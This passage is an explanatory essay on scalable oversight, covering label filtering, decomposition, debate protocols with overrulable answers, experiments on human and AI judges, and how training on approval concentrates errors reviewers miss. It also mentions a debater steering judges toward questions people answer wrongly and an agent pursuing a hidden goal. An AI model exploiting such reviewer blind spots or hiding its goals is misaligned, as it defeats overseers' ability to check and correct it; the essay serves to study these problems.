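The mathematics result is encouraging for easy-to-hard training because the teacher could solve hardly any of the test problems. But ordinary weak labels already produced most of the improvement, so much of it probably came from ability the student already had. In chess, the larger Qwen student did better with trusted labels than with true ones, mainly because the filter chose more useful puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but used the recorded best moves as labels, the student scored 43.6%. The chosen puzzles were easier than average, but training on random puzzles of matching difficulty helped only the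 smaller students.

The filter learns which labels to trust from similar questions whose true labels are known. The network that selected general-knowledge answers was trained on a different set of multiple-choice questions. It worked on new question sets in the same format, but trust functions became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. For mathematics, the network was trained on easier problems and then scored answers to harder ones, and 69% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 98% in general knowledge. A filter trained on easy inputs therefore has to generalize correctly to hard ones, just as the student does. A network also can't read a person's internal state as directly as a model's, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

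They also offer a rule for how many labels to keep. The developer checks a small sample of the target inputs, then picks the lowest trust threshold that keeps an upper confidence bound on the share of wrong labels within a limit, such as 10%. In their chess data this kept 16.1% of the labels. The limit applies to the average over all the kept labels, so the error rate on hard inputs can be much higher. In the four-cell example, a filter could keep every mark on easy code and two thirds of the marks on hard code, and only 10% of the kept marks would be wrong. But if it couldn't distinguish right marks from wrong ones on hard code, 70% of the marks it kept on hard positives would be wrong.

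### Breaking a hard question into easier ones

Abstention leaves the hard inputs unlabeled, so decomposition tries to label them by asking people different questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. A reviewer who can't tell whether a long program is correct may still be able to tell whether it returns the right output for one short list. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, and each has a reason to find the small question that exposes the other's mistake. If one system points out that a function fails on a list with a repeated element, the reviewer only has to check that list.

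Errors on small questions add up, however. If all 20 steps of a program must be correct, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct steps, they will approve every step of a correct program only 36% of the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which a series of small checks is still reliable. In its protocol, a person questions a language model about its claim, rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, and accepts it after a set number of passes. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time and a true one at least 98% of the time, with human mistakes included in both figures. With five checks, the person accepts at most 3% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With ten, they accept at most 0.1% of false claims and at least 82% of true ones.

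These guarantees hold whatever strategy the language model uses, as long as the two rates are right for every claim and every point in the conversation. The person using the protocol has to supply those rates, though the structure of some tasks provides one of them. If a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks any of them, checking a requirement at random will expose this at least 2% of the time. But if people are usually wrong about a particular kind of step, the assumed limit is false for any claim that depends on it, and repeating the check won't help. Splitting up the work can also make the individual judgments worse. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

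Debate can reach a verdict with even fewer questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that inspecting very little of a debate's transcript can be enough for the judge, even on complex tasks. This saves human time, but it also means that one systematic error can decide the outcome.

### Letting a debater overrule some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that tolerates some of these errors. The proposal starts from a large procedure that would settle a question by asking people many smaller ones. Running the full procedure would be impractical, so a debate skips most of the steps. Averaging can remove random human errors, but systematic errors would make even the full procedure give wrong answers, so imitating it well would not correct them.

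He proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a question in his set, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's statement is false and her argument depends on human mistakes, Bob can correct exactly the answers that people get wrong. But he can also replace correct answers with false ones when her statement is true. So when both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if some argument for her statement survives errors in any share ε of the answers.

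Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 of them. If Alice's argument is a single chain of 20 answers, Bob breaks it by overruling one. If she has 101 separate chains with no question in common, he can break at most 100, and she wins. The drawback of this protection is that Alice loses when a true statement has only a few independent arguments in its favour. For example, she could not successfully defend a program whose correctness depends on one delicate step, even if that step was sound.

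Other work on debate has a similar requirement. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, say the best earlier protocol works for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions into subproblems. They tie stability to block sensitivity, a standard measure of how many separate groups of answers could each change the final result.

The proposal's weak point is the phrase "a share of questions", because a share depends on how often each question comes up. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters bring to them. People might be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but Alice gains by steering the debate towards that 1%. Suppose half of the questions in the debates come from that 1%. If ε is 1% of the questions in the debates, Bob can correct only one in every 50 wrong answers. If ε is instead 1% of ordinary questions, Bob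 can overrule all of the wrong answers, but he can also overrule every correct answer to an unusual question, so Alice cannot defend true statements that depend on such questions. A developer can observe which questions the debaters ask, but has to assume how often people answer them wrongly.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving had wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but many of the questions people would have to answer have no true answers to compare theirs with. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide some information about ε if the distribution of questions is known. He also suggested raising ε until the debate stops making progress on useful tasks and then lowering it a little, though he called this option not amazing.

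The first reply works where the previous section's expert checks work, but it leaves the hardest questions open. The second shows how much overruling a debate can tolerate, but people may get a larger or smaller share of answers wrong. The same discussion raised another difficulty by replacing the human with a source that knows whether any given computer program will ever stop running. To defend a claim about one program, Alice may need answers about a few related programs. These are such a small share of all programs that Bob could overrule every answer she needs.

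### How people judge debates and AI answers

Experiments with real judges show that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about little-known technologies. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated over three rounds, each arguing for one of the claims. People chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single model argued for one of the claims and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not improve.

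Debate raised these judges' average accuracy from below half to above half, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The average also doesn't show whether the majority was right about each claim. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The judge also has to check what the debaters claim. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems, another criticised the solution, and a weaker one judged it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested its objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Where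 debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A single criticism did nearly as well as a longer exchange. Five combinations are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that debate works by giving the judge something easier to check.

Two other experiments are consistent with that. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points the judge could verify, which raised accuracy by 12.9% on average. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people who based their verdicts on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although the sample was small.

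When people can't judge an answer, they may accept it instead of abstaining or looking for an easier question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Confirmation Bias*. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, successful conversations were shorter, averaging 4.5 human turns against 5.6 for unsuccessful ones, and people did best when they didn't question the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If people know 30% of the answers and the model answers 75% of the others correctly, this strategy scores 82.5% even if nobody catches any of the model's mistakes on the questions they can't answer. The benefit disappears once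 the model can answer every question that people can.

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four hard questions each and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. Others who also saw arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

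Their main experiment gave people more time and better sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants said how likely they thought each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

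GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list were right on 73%, and those without it on 74%, so both groups did about as well as they would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. The lists may have been part of the problem, because experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

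Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply only to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about oversight in general. The models are also old. Still, a reviewer who always defers to the model on hard questions produces labels that carry no information about which answers are right, and training on them rewards the model for its own mistakes. If the reviewer abstained instead, the developer would at least know which labels were missing.

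### Errors that survive review

All of these methods become less reliable when the system under review learns from the reviews. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a system on human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

The version of the four-cell example in which reviewers miss faults shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that each round of training removes the kinds of fault that reviewers catch, which are 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and leaves the others in place:

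| Training rounds | Hard faults as a share of remaining faults | Share of remaining faults that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 18% |
| 1 | 78% | 56% |
| 2 | 98% | 69% |

The total number of faults falls to a tenth, but the reviewers' average error rate on faulty code nearly quadruples, even though their skill hasn't changed. A limit such as Irving's ε would also have to hold for the remaining errors, and training selects for those that people miss.

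Bowkis and colleagues consider one hard judgment, whether a new AI agent is safe to deploy. In the plan they examine, AI agents do much of the research behind that judgment, and researchers combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden goal. People may need to interpret each result, because nobody can safely let a dangerous agent misbehave to see whether it will. Splitting the judgment into parts still helps if people judge each part more accurately than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues think it is an open question how often they do.

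Combining the parts is difficult even if each one is sound. Suppose ten papers all conclude that an agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and makes all ten conclusions wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Judges can share errors in the same way, but papers can share assumptions, methods and AI authors as well as reviewers. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing debate protocols don't solve this problem, because they usually treat the parts as steps in a deductive argument and have no good way to combine uncertain conclusions whose errors are correlated.

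Relying on fewer papers would make the connections easier to trace. But if an AI agent selects the papers, the safety estimate depends on the agent's judgment of which evidence matters, and people may find that judgment no easier to check than the original question.
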